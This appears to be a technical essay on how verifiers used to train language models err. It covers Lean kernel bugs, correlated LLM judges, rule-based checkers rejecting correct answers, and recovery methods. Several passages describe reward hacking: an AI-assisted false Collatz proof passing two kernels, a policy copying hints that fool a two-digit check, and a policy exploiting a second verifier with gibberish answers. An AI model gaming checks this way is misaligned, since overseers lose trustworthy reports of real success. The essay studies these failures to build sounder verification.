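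In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce the faults behind joint failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence when failures are very rare. If three checkers each accepted one wrong answer in 100,000, independence would predict one joint failure in 10^15. Nobody could run enough tests to distinguish that rate from one in a billion.

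N-version programming was long used mostly in safety-critical systems because of its cost. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have begun experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

### Two Lean kernels that accepted a false proof

Lean has several kernels, so a designer can require more than one to accept a proof. The main alternative to the official kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Lean's Comparator can run nanoda as an optional second check.

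In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple rule for halving and tripling whole numbers always leads to 1. He produced it with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false" and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour.

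The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug and failed because of an unrelated one. Someone else had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report, according to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

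If each of k checkers accepts a wrong answer with probability a, the chance that all of them accept it is a^k only if a wrong answer that fools one checker is no more likely than others to fool the next. That condition can fail even when the checkers' bugs are unrelated, because someone who knows a bug in each of two kernels can write a single file that triggers both.

The second kernel still made the attack harder, and it could make an exploit much harder for a policy to learn by chance. Suppose a policy makes 256 attempts per training step, and one attempt in a thousand triggers each bug. With one kernel, a rewarded exploit occurs about every four steps. With two kernels and independent triggers, one occurs about every 3,900 steps, and attempts that trigger only one bug get no reward. This protection is weaker against a policy that has learned about both bugs and deliberately combines them.

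According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug a few days before the Collatz proof, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but it did not affect people who used Comparator as recommended. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists two soundness bugs that did affect Comparator's users, including the one behind the Collatz proof. Also running an up-to-date version of a kernel such as nanoda would have protected them.

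The next release fixed three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that nanoda had one of them too. The table compares these three bugs and the July bug across the official kernel, nanoda and a third kernel, lean4lean.

| Bug in the official kernel | Fix released | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
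| Behind the Collatz proof | 28 July | did not have it | had it |
| Stored results of earlier comparisons | 14 September | caught the false proofs | not reported |
| Missing check | 14 September | had it | believed not to have it |
| Memory management | 14 September | unaffected | not reported |

Lean4lean had the July bug because its authors had ported that part of the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes the whole program as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". A port inherits the original's mistakes unless the person porting it notices them. Adding lean4lean to the panel in July would probably not have stopped the Collatz proof, since it shared the bug that let the proof past the official kernel.

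A port can still catch some errors. Lean4lean apparently lacks the missing-check bug, which nanoda had even though it is the more independent of the two. If so, current versions of all three kernels together would have rejected the false proofs in every row of the table.

Counting kernels overstates how many independent checks a designer has, because some kernels share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that sonanoda started from nanoda's code, while its *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota was written from scratch. Judged by shared code alone, kiota is the better addition to a panel that already includes nanoda.

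Each kernel also adds wrong rejections. lean4lean rejects seven of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, and kiota declines three. One large proof is in both groups, so a panel with both kernels wrongly rejects at most nine of the 150.

The Arena also helps developers remove shared bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* appears to cover the missing check. An older official kernel accepts the test's invalid proof, but the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all reject it. Such tests help remove only the shared bugs that someone has already found, and AI systems are now finding new ones quickly.

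### Two proof checkers on the same conjectures

Checkers can disagree for reasons other than mistakes about the logic. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) had language models try to prove or disprove 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. He checked the results with SafeVerify, then also ran all of one model's submissions through Comparator.

SafeVerify accepted solutions to 147 conjectures by the model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Comparator accepted 144. The difference hides disagreements in both directions:

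| | Conjectures |
|---|---|
| Both checkers accepted | 142 |
| Only SafeVerify accepted | 5 |
| Only Comparator accepted | 2 |

All five conjectures in the second row had an unusual defect in their Lean statements. The two proofs in the third row were valid, but SafeVerify ran out of time or memory. Requiring both checkers to accept would have excluded the five doubtful results and lost two valid proofs, or 1.4% of the 144 that Comparator accepted.

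A third verdict, "unknown", would have avoided even that loss. If SafeVerify had returned it when it ran out of resources, the designer could have accepted any proof that one checker accepted and neither rejected. That rule gives 144 here. It is risky if submitters can cause timeouts deliberately, because a policy could then get a wrong proof accepted by making the checker that would have rejected it time out.

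The two programs are independent tools for the same job, but both rely on Lean's official kernel unless the designer adds another. Their agreement is evidence that neither mishandled the comparison of statements or the list of axioms, but it is almost no evidence that the kernel they share is free of bugs.

Checkers can also agree on a proof even if the statement was badly translated. An AI system translated these conjectures into Lean. Adamczewski did not validate the translations further and expects that at least some are wrong.

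### Rejecting a proof after one reported flaw

For proofs in ordinary language, the checkers are usually language models, and the simplest approach is to have one model read the same proof several times. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if the model reports a serious flaw in any reading. The prompt tells the model to overlook minor errors that are easy to fix.

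They tried three ways of organising the readings. The simple version checks the whole proof n times. The vertical version splits the proof into short chunks and has the model focus on one at a time, with the rest as context. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, or only one if the error is obvious.

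Huang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems that people had graded out of 7. They counted only solutions with full marks as correct. The table gives the error rates for GPT-5-mini, with the 34% calculated from the combined score they report.

| | One check | Progressive, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs rejected | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 34% | 18.4% |
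| J | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Here the stricter rule improves J too, because a single check errs mostly by accepting flawed proofs. But the three checks together still accept 18.4% of flawed proofs, whereas three independent checks that each accepted 34% would together accept only about 4%. Some of these acceptances may be defensible, since a solution that lost one mark for a small omission counts as flawed in the data, while the model was prompted to forgive such omissions.

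Wrong rejections also overlap. On the 300-solution subset used for the main experiments, a single check accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs. If 12 checks had been independent, all 12 would have accepted only 0.923^12, or 38%, of them. Huang and colleagues report a score of 0.87 for 12 checks, where the score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A score that high is possible only if the 12 checks together accept at least 77% of correct proofs. The checks must therefore reject many of the same correct proofs, so requiring them all to agree rejects far fewer correct proofs than the formula suggests.

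The progressive version scored nearly as high on this subset, 0.85, with a fifth of the computation of 12 full readings. Reading smaller pieces closely seems to be a better use of computation than rereading the whole proof.

Majority voting barely changed the results, however many readings it used. Huang and colleagues explain that a single reading rarely detects a subtle error. Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of detecting a certain flaw. With 11 independent readings, the chance that a majority detect it is only 8%, lower than for a single reading, but the chance that at least one does is 98%. Majority voting does help with flaws that each reading has more than a 50% chance of detecting, so the gains and losses can cancel out. The earlier calculation, in which a majority vote had the highest J, assumed that every wrong answer was equally easy to catch.

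**Many proofs that seemed wrongly rejected contained real errors.** Huang and colleagues read a sample of the proofs that human graders had given full marks but progressive verification had rejected. They classified the reported flaws as critical, minor or nonsense.

| Verifier | Rejections reviewed | Critical flaw | Minor flaw | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
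| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In half of the sampled rejections, GPT-5-mini was right and the graders were wrong. If that share held for the whole data set, its rate of wrong rejections would be about 8% instead of 15%. This is only a rough correction, because the samples are small and the people who judged them had developed the method. By contrast, nearly all the objections from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, were nonsense, and if one objection is enough to reject a proof, each of these leads to the rejection of a correct answer.

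The strict rule also helped when a model used the objections to revise its work. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 without verification, 17 with 12 full readings per round and 22 with the progressive version. On one problem, its score fell from 6 to 4 with both verification methods. Huang and colleagues also saw the model spoil correct solutions to other problems during revision, which is another drawback of wrong rejections.

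### Errors that repeated readings still miss

Dividing a proof by line count may separate a claim from the assumptions it needs. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, instead have a language model rewrite the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model checks every module separately, and a further call filters out objections that are not serious enough to count. The procedure runs up to eight times, and the proof is rejected if any run finds an error.

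In one olympiad solution, an early step proved that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as if all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. The model detected the difference when both statements were in the same module.

Barkallah and colleagues measure recall, the share of known errors that the verifier finds, and precision, here the share of reported errors that match known ones. Another run can add reports but not remove any, so recall can only stay the same or rise, while precision tends to fall. Plotting the two for one to eight runs gives a curve that a designer can use to choose how strict the verifier should be.

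Eight runs of the modular method found about 90% of the flawed steps in competition proofs, as did eight runs of a model that read the original proof. The modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. When one flagged step was enough to reject a whole proof, the modular method caught more of the flawed proofs, but its precision was not always higher.

Finding errors in research papers was much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing 109 specific errors that their authors had later corrected. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of these errors, though the modular method found more. Both also reported several errors per paper that matched no known correction. Some of those may be real mistakes that the authors never noticed or announced, so the true precision is probably higher than measured.

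Repetition added little in a third test, on 16 research-level proofs with 24 errors identified by expert referees. One run of the modular method found 66% of the errors, and more runs raised this only to 71%. If runs missed errors independently, two would have found 88%. Reading the original proof found 54% in one run, and further runs found hardly any more. The modular runs shared one rewritten version of each proof to save money, so if the rewriting dropped or repaired a flaw, every run would have missed it.

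### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using different models should reduce the overlap in checkers' errors, but often not by much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi cite, compared nine judges on items with known labels. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes came from overusing the label "contradiction", so the judges shared a bias as well as finding the same items hard.

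The title's figure comes from a standard formula for correlated votes. If each pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then averaging k judges reduces random variation only as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, this is 2.18. As k grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited supply of judges with this correlation would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes.

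This number is a useful warning, but it measures the reliability of an average, not the error rate of a unanimous panel. A unanimous panel is wrong only when every judge is wrong in the same direction, and two panels with the same average correlation can differ in how often that happens. The 5.1% figure is more informative for a designer who requires unanimity, though it includes items of every label and comes from a task other than checking solutions.

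Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. A panel made up of the best model from each provider may therefore give less protection than its size and variety suggest.

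They also found that the pattern of shared errors affects which voting method works best. Some errors were common to most of the judges, while others were concentrated in a smaller group. Unanimity handles the smaller group's errors well, because one judge outside the group can reject the answer, but the panel has no way to correct errors that most of its judges share.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' shared mistakes and choose the voting method before applying it to new data. A new judge for a unanimous panel should be tested on the wrong answers that all the existing judges accept, to measure how many it rejects. A judge with mediocre overall accuracy may be the best addition if it catches errors that the others miss and rarely rejects correct answers.

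According to Gupta and Joshi, giving correlated judges less weight helped in one study but closed only a little of the gap in another, and neither study tested it in reinforcement learning. Training would also require regularly replacing the trusted examples with the policy's recent answers.

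## What rejected correct answers cost in training signal

Three checkers that each reject 10% of correct answers can together reject 27% of them, and a verifier that bans one proof method rejects every proof that needs it. How much training signal a policy loses depends on how often it solves the problem and on whether the verifier rejects some correct answers to every problem or all correct answers to some problems.

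### Groups without a reward

Suppose a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects a share f of the correct ones. If the policy's pass rate is p, an answer earns a reward with probability p(1 − f), because it must be correct and the verifier must then accept it. If the verifier's errors are independent, a group of G answers earns no reward with probability

(1 − p(1 − f))^G

and the policy learns nothing from that group. The table compares a verifier that accepts every correct answer with one that rejects 40% of them. Some verifiers do lose that many: Gupta and Joshi report that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct answers in one test while accepting only 2.0% of wrong ones.

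| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with a reward, f = 0 | Groups of 8 with a reward, f = 0.4 | Group size that makes up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 9% | 14 |
| 10% | 57% | 39% | 14 |
| 50% | over 99% | 94% | 16 |

At a pass rate of 2%, a group that contains a correct answer usually contains only one, so rejecting 40% of correct answers removes nearly 40% of the rewarded groups. At a pass rate of 50%, if the verifier rejects one correct answer, it will usually accept another in the same group.

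Some trainers discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample more until the batch is full, as DAPO does. Wrong rejections increase the computation this takes. At a pass rate of 10%, collecting 128 useful groups means sampling about 225 groups with the first verifier and 328 with the second.

Rejecting a correct answer can also weaken the training signal in groups where another answer is still rewarded. If two of eight answers are correct and the verifier accepts both, each gets an advantage of +1.73. If it rejects one, that answer gets −0.38 and the other gets +2.65. The total advantage of the two correct answers falls by about a third, from 3.46 to 2.27.

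### Updates that compare correct answers with each other

On easy problems, where almost every group earns some reward, wrong rejections do a different kind of harm. When all eight answers in a group are correct, a perfect verifier gives them equal rewards and the policy rightly learns nothing. But suppose five of the eight answers to the marble problem are 1/3, three are 12/36, and the verifier rejects unreduced fractions. Then each 1/3 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each 12/36 gets −1.29, so the update only favours one form of the correct answer over another.

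At a pass rate of 95%, 66% of groups of eight answers are entirely correct. If the verifier rejects 40% of correct answers, nearly all of these groups produce an update, and about two thirds of all updates compare correct answers only with each other. The policy also learns less from wrong answers. A single wrong answer in a group with seven accepted correct ones gets an advantage of −2.65. If the verifier rejects three of those seven, the wrong answer and the three rejected correct ones each get −1.

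If the rejections are random, the updates that favor some correct answers over others cancel out over many groups, though the noise still slows learning late in training, as Rad and colleagues derived. If the rejections are systematic, the policy gradually stops using the rejected form. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) cites a study in which one policy gave over 99% of its answers in a single format under certain reward settings.

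### How many rejected answers were correct

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large measurement of wrong rejections in mathematics data. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 answers that followed the required format. Two language models then compared each of these with the reference answer, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake.

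The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not β, the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. The model gave about a million answers in all. If Prime Verifier rightly accepted most of the remaining 800,000 or so, β was only about 10% to 15%. Gupta and Joshi report similar rates for mathematics, where rule-based checkers on average reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, but on general-science questions the checkers reject 42% to 65%.

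Differences in wording caused the most wrong rejections, followed by formatting and notation. These are some of the examples that Xu and colleagues give:

| Difference | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A stopped clock shows the correct time more often | stopped |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Solutions listed separately | 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 |
| Equivalent expression | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
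| Rounding | 600/7 | 85.71 |

The last row is debatable. Since 85.71 only approximates 600/7, a designer who wants exact answers would call the rejection correct. The count of 87,000 therefore depends partly on how much rounding the two language models accepted.

Xu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems, with Prime Verifier as the reward and eight answers per problem, and had language models recheck the answers. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer to 50% of the problems, but only 35% truly had none. The policy therefore received no reward on nearly a quarter of the 65% it had solved at least once. Over the whole run, about 20% of all answers were correct but rejected by Prime Verifier.

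The loss on these problems is probably larger than usual, because Xu and colleagues picked them for their low pass rates. A problem's measured pass rate can be low just because the checker rejects correct answers to it.

TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to recover the lost rewards, rechecks every answer that Prime Verifier rejects. Adding it made training steps only 6% slower. The table shows final accuracy with each reward.

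| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer to each. On the other three tests, the average rose by 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second.

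Two features of the experiment bias this comparison in opposite directions. Prime Verifier had already rejected a correct answer to every training problem, so TinyV had more wrong rejections to correct than it would in ordinary data. But Prime Verifier also graded the three standard tests, which favours a policy that has learned to write answers in the forms Prime Verifier accepts.

### What later work changed

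In later studies, the loss looks smaller and more dependent on the data. Egashira and colleagues found that wrong rejections mostly just delay training when the policy can avoid them. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, and that in another study a far more accurate verifier improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Xin's study suggests that a stricter rule may lose little training signal on problems with simple answers. In the study, four rule-based checkers scored about 25,000 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With exact character matching, 67.0% of the groups had equal rewards and so would have produced no update. With the most lenient rules, which parse fractions and ignore the order of lists, the figure was still 64.8%. Most of these groups were uninformative because the problem was too hard or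 too easy for the model. However, even the lenient rules may miss some answers that a language model would recognise as correct.

Rejecting correct answers has also misled researchers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that took answers a checker had rejected and used them as training labels that were meant to be wrong. On inspection, 16.4% of those labels were correct. According to Xin, the study showed that earlier claims of successful training on entirely wrong labels were an artefact of correct labels mixed in with the wrong ones.

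### An audit with proven errors

Xu and colleagues used language models to decide which rejections were wrong. Xin's audit in *Where the Verifier Fails* avoids the need for a judge by rewriting a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number. A verifier that rejects the rewritten answer has provably made an error.

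The audit used 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifier configurations. The table covers only meaning-preserving rewrites in forms the verifier is supposed to handle. It excludes tests for wrong acceptances and tests of forms outside the verifier's stated support.

| Configuration | Rewrites accepted (%) | Rewrites that got a verdict (%) |
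|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser derived from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2 | 100 |
| Cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9 | 100 |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8 | 100 |

The bottom two rows are both Math-Verify with different settings, and their verdicts differed on 49.9% of the pairs. Two laboratories that report using Math-Verify could therefore have trained on very different rewards.

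The cascade did not wrongly reject any rewrite it judged. It failed to parse the other 12.7%, which amounts to answering "unknown".

The audit's rates do not estimate β in training, because real policies produce some kinds of rewrite more often than others. Half of the tests for Math-Verify's default setting changed only spacing or punctuation, and these tests caused 93% of its failures. It accepted about 97% of the remaining rewrites. A policy that never puts a full stop or a line break after its answer would rarely trigger most of the errors in the audit.

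Xin calls the audit's rates a lower bound on the rate of about 38% measured on real model outputs. If the 38% comes from Xu and colleagues, the comparison doesn't hold, because their figure is a share of rejections and so has a different denominator. The plain-expression setting also failed on 46% of the rewrites, which is too high to be a lower bound on 38%.

### Losses on hard problems

An average false rejection rate can also hide which problems lose their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verifier wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If errors are distributed like this, the verifier can look accurate overall and still remove about half of the rewards for the hardest problems, where rewards are scarcest.

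For example, suppose half of the problems have a pass rate of 5% and the other half 95%, and the verifier has those two rejection rates. It rejects only 3% of all correct answers, because most correct answers are to easy problems. But on the hard problems, the share of groups of eight answers with at least one rewarded answer falls from 34% to 19%, assuming the verifier accepts no wrong answers.

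The figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which studied language models as judges. The study measured each problem's difficulty by how often 15 models solved it, then used the same models to judge the solutions without the reference answers. To analyze wrong rejections, it took 5,000 correct solutions from each difficulty level and examined the verdicts of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

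The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which fails when the judge can't solve the problem. Another model reviewed GPT-4o's wrong rejections on hard problems and flagged a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of them. Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict also recognised fewer correct answers on harder problems.

On multiple-choice questions, a judge of this kind can accept wrong answers more often than correct ones. If the correct option is A and the judge always arrives at B, it rejects every response that chose A and accepts every response that chose B. With three options and wrong answers split evenly between B and C, it accepts half of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones. Its J on that problem is −0.5, so training would make B more common. Zhou and colleagues found accuracy below chance on hard reasoning questions and give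 this as the explanation.

These rates do not carry over to Prime Verifier or Math-Verify, which have the reference answer and so do not need to solve the problem. The evidence on how their errors vary with difficulty is weak. In Xu and colleagues' data, the share of rejected answers that were actually correct was highest, at over 50%, for a collection of Chinese school exercises. But that share tends to be high wherever the model makes few real mistakes, so it doesn't show that rule-based checkers do worse on easy problems. Xin's audit groups the errors it found by the form of the answer, not by difficulty.

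### When more samples do not help

Larger groups can make up for wrong rejections only if every problem has some correct answers that the verifier accepts. For example, two verifiers might each reject 40% of correct answers overall. The first rejects 40% on every problem, and the second rejects every correct answer to 40% of the problems and none to the rest. The table shows how many problems yield at least one reward if the pass rate is 10% on every problem.

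| Answers sampled per problem | Loss spread evenly | Loss concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39% | 34% |
| 16 | 63% | 49% |
| 64 | 98% | 60% |

A trainer could easily mistake one verifier for the other with only eight answers per problem. With 64, the first verifier rewards at least one answer to nearly every problem, but the second can never do so for more than 60% of problems.

Real errors do seem to cluster by problem. In Xin's study of groups, the correlation between a checker's errors on different answers to the same problem was 0.53, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the checker errs on all eight answers or none. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, eight answers with this correlation are as informative about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was between about 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, square roots and intervals, and close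 to zero for units and percent signs. A checker that cannot parse an interval will probably reject every correct answer in the group, whereas only some of the answers may include a unit.

The correlation of 0.53 partly reflects differences in problem difficulty, not only how the checker treats correct answers. A group without correct answers cannot contain a wrong rejection, so wrong rejections would cluster even if the checker treated every correct answer alike. Xin does not separate the two effects. The study also computed the correlation from the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, without human labels to confirm which verdicts were wrong.

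A policy can escape a concentrated loss if it only has to write its answers differently, as with the 2,062 unreduced fractions that the cascade in Xin's audit failed to judge. On the question about the stopped clock, if a checker compares the answer with the reference sentence character by character, the policy has almost no chance of escaping the loss, because it would have to reproduce that sentence exactly by accident. A judge that always solves a certain problem wrongly will reject the correct answer however it is written.

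Rewards alone are not enough to identify the affected problems. If a problem receives no reward in 64 attempts, it may be too hard for the policy, or the verifier may be rejecting every correct answer. Under the evenly spread loss in the table, a problem with a 10% pass rate would receive no reward in 64 attempts only about 2% of the time, so problems that go unrewarded in all 64 are worth inspecting by hand.

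Trainers often leave out problems that rule-based checkers handle badly, according to Xu and colleagues, but this can also hurt performance. The researchers trained the same two models on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers from another collection, again with Prime Verifier as the reward. Although their rewards were more reliable, these models scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower on HardVerify-Math than the ones trained with Prime Verifier on problems it often misjudged. The two collections may differ in other ways, so answer format may not explain the whole gap.

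## Recovering rejected correct answers without admitting wrong ones

A trainer can keep problems that a strict verifier handles badly, instead of leaving them out, and try to recover the correct answers the verifier rejects. This requires more information than the verifier's verdicts provide.

### The limit on using verdicts alone

In September 2026, Moya and colleagues proved a limit on the related task of reducing wrong acceptances. A method that learns about correctness only from the verifier's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer wrong acceptances without losing correct answers, even if it also has access to the problems, the answers, the policy's parameters and every update.

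Suppose a checker accepts both 1/3 and 33/100 for the marble problem, and the policy produces both. The argument then runs as follows:

1. One assignment of correctness makes 1/3 correct and 33/100 wrong. Another makes 33/100 correct and 1/3 wrong. Both fit the verdicts, because the checker accepts both answers.
2. Correctness affects training only through the verdicts. With the same random choices, training therefore produces the same record under either assignment, and a method that sees only this record makes the same change to the policy.
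3. Under the first assignment, 33/100 must become less likely while 1/3 must not. Under the second, the reverse must happen. No single change does both.

Anyone who knows arithmetic can tell which assignment is right, but that knowledge does not come from the verdicts. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all tasks, but it does not rule out methods that have such knowledge or happen to work on a particular task. A penalty for moving away from the original model does not help, because it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

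Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but a conservative verifier sometimes does. The limit still holds without this assumption, because dropping it only adds more possible assignments and leaves the two conflicting ones in place. The same swap also works on rejected answers. If a checker rejects both 12/36 and 1/4, its verdicts don't indicate which one to recover, so any recovery method needs other information.

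### Labelling a sample of accepted answers

Moya and colleagues audit some accepted answers to check whether they are correct. The trainer uses the errors found to estimate which change to the parameters would make wrong acceptances more likely, then subtracts that change from the ordinary update. If each accepted answer has a one-in-four chance of being audited, the trainer counts each error four times so that the estimate is right on average.

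Subtracting this direction can also make correct answers less likely, because the same parameters produce both. The trainer therefore first removes the part that would change the overall acceptance rate. If h is the direction that raises wrong acceptances and g the direction that raises all acceptances, what remains is

h − (g·h / g·g) g

For a small step, subtracting this leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so any probability removed from accepted wrong answers moves to accepted correct ones.

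Even with a conservative verifier, training can reduce the total number of correct answers. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 30 are correct and accepted, 20 are correct but rejected, and 10 are wrong but accepted. Training might change these numbers to 38, 10 and 2. The verifier still accepts 40 answers, and fewer of them are wrong, but the total number of correct answers has dropped from 50 to 48.

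Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong somewhere in the other ten, so copying it earned a reward. The model first learned from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers each. The results in the table are averages over five runs.

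| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong but accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (before GRPO) | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO without audits | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| All accepted answers audited | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| A quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| All audited, simpler correction | 98.4 | 1.2 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 labels per run instead of 293. Training with the simpler correction, which subtracts h unchanged, reached about the same final accuracy but more slowly. After five rounds, 66% of answers were correct, compared with 85% with the other correction.

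This was an easy case for audits, because more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. If only one accepted answer in a thousand were wrong, 72 audits would have a 7% chance of including a wrong answer. Auditing accepted answers also doesn't directly help recover the correct answers that a verifier rejects.

### Consulting a second verifier after a rejection

The most direct way to recover correct answers that a strict rule rejects is to have a language model recheck all the rule's rejections, as TinyV does. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both stages of this design. They used GPT-4o to label models' answers to 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections, after confirming on 200 examples that its labels agreed closely with people's. The table shows the share of correct answers from the reasoning model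 DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that each of three rule-based checkers accepted.

| Checker | MATH (%) | DeepScaleR (%) | ORZ-Math (%) | Skywork-OR1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 |

All three verifiers had a precision of about 99% or higher on every collection. But they rejected some correct answers, such as 45° when the reference was π/4. Math-Verify rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones.

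Let α₁ and β₁ be the rule's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, and α₂ and β₂ the second verifier's rates on the answers it sees. An answer passes if either stage accepts it, so the combined rates are

α = α₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂ and β = β₁β₂

A strict rule sends nearly every wrong answer to the second verifier, so α is almost equal to α₂. The rule's strictness does not protect against the second verifier's mistakes. Requiring both the rule and the second verifier to accept an answer would protect against them, but it would not recover any correct answers that the rule rejects.

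The next table shows how three second verifiers, each with 1.5 billion parameters, handled the answers that Math-Verify rejected, averaged over the four collections.

| Second verifier | Correct answers recovered (%) | Precision on these answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49 | 68 |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 62 | 73 |
| general-verifier | 86 | 90 |

Nearly a third of the rejected answers that the first model accepted were wrong. Math-Verify and this model together still had a precision of 98.6% on DeepScaleR, which obscures the model's errors because Math-Verify supplied most of the acceptances.

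Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR problems. The policy's best average over six tests was 55.1% with Math-Verify alone and 58.3% with the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model added as a second stage. When GPT-4o, rather than a rule, graded the tests, the scores were 58.4% and 60.4%, so the gain shrank from 3.2 points to 2.0. Gupta and Joshi reported a gain of 2.3 points, with 25.7% more training time.

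The fine-tuned version was more accurate on fixed data by both measures, but the policy learned to exploit it. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not. Accuracy on the tests then fell and training collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. In one case the reference answer was 0.3, and the verifier interpreted the policy's answer as the set {0.3} and accepted it as equivalent. The rule alone would have rejected all of these answers, but the second stage overturned its verdicts.

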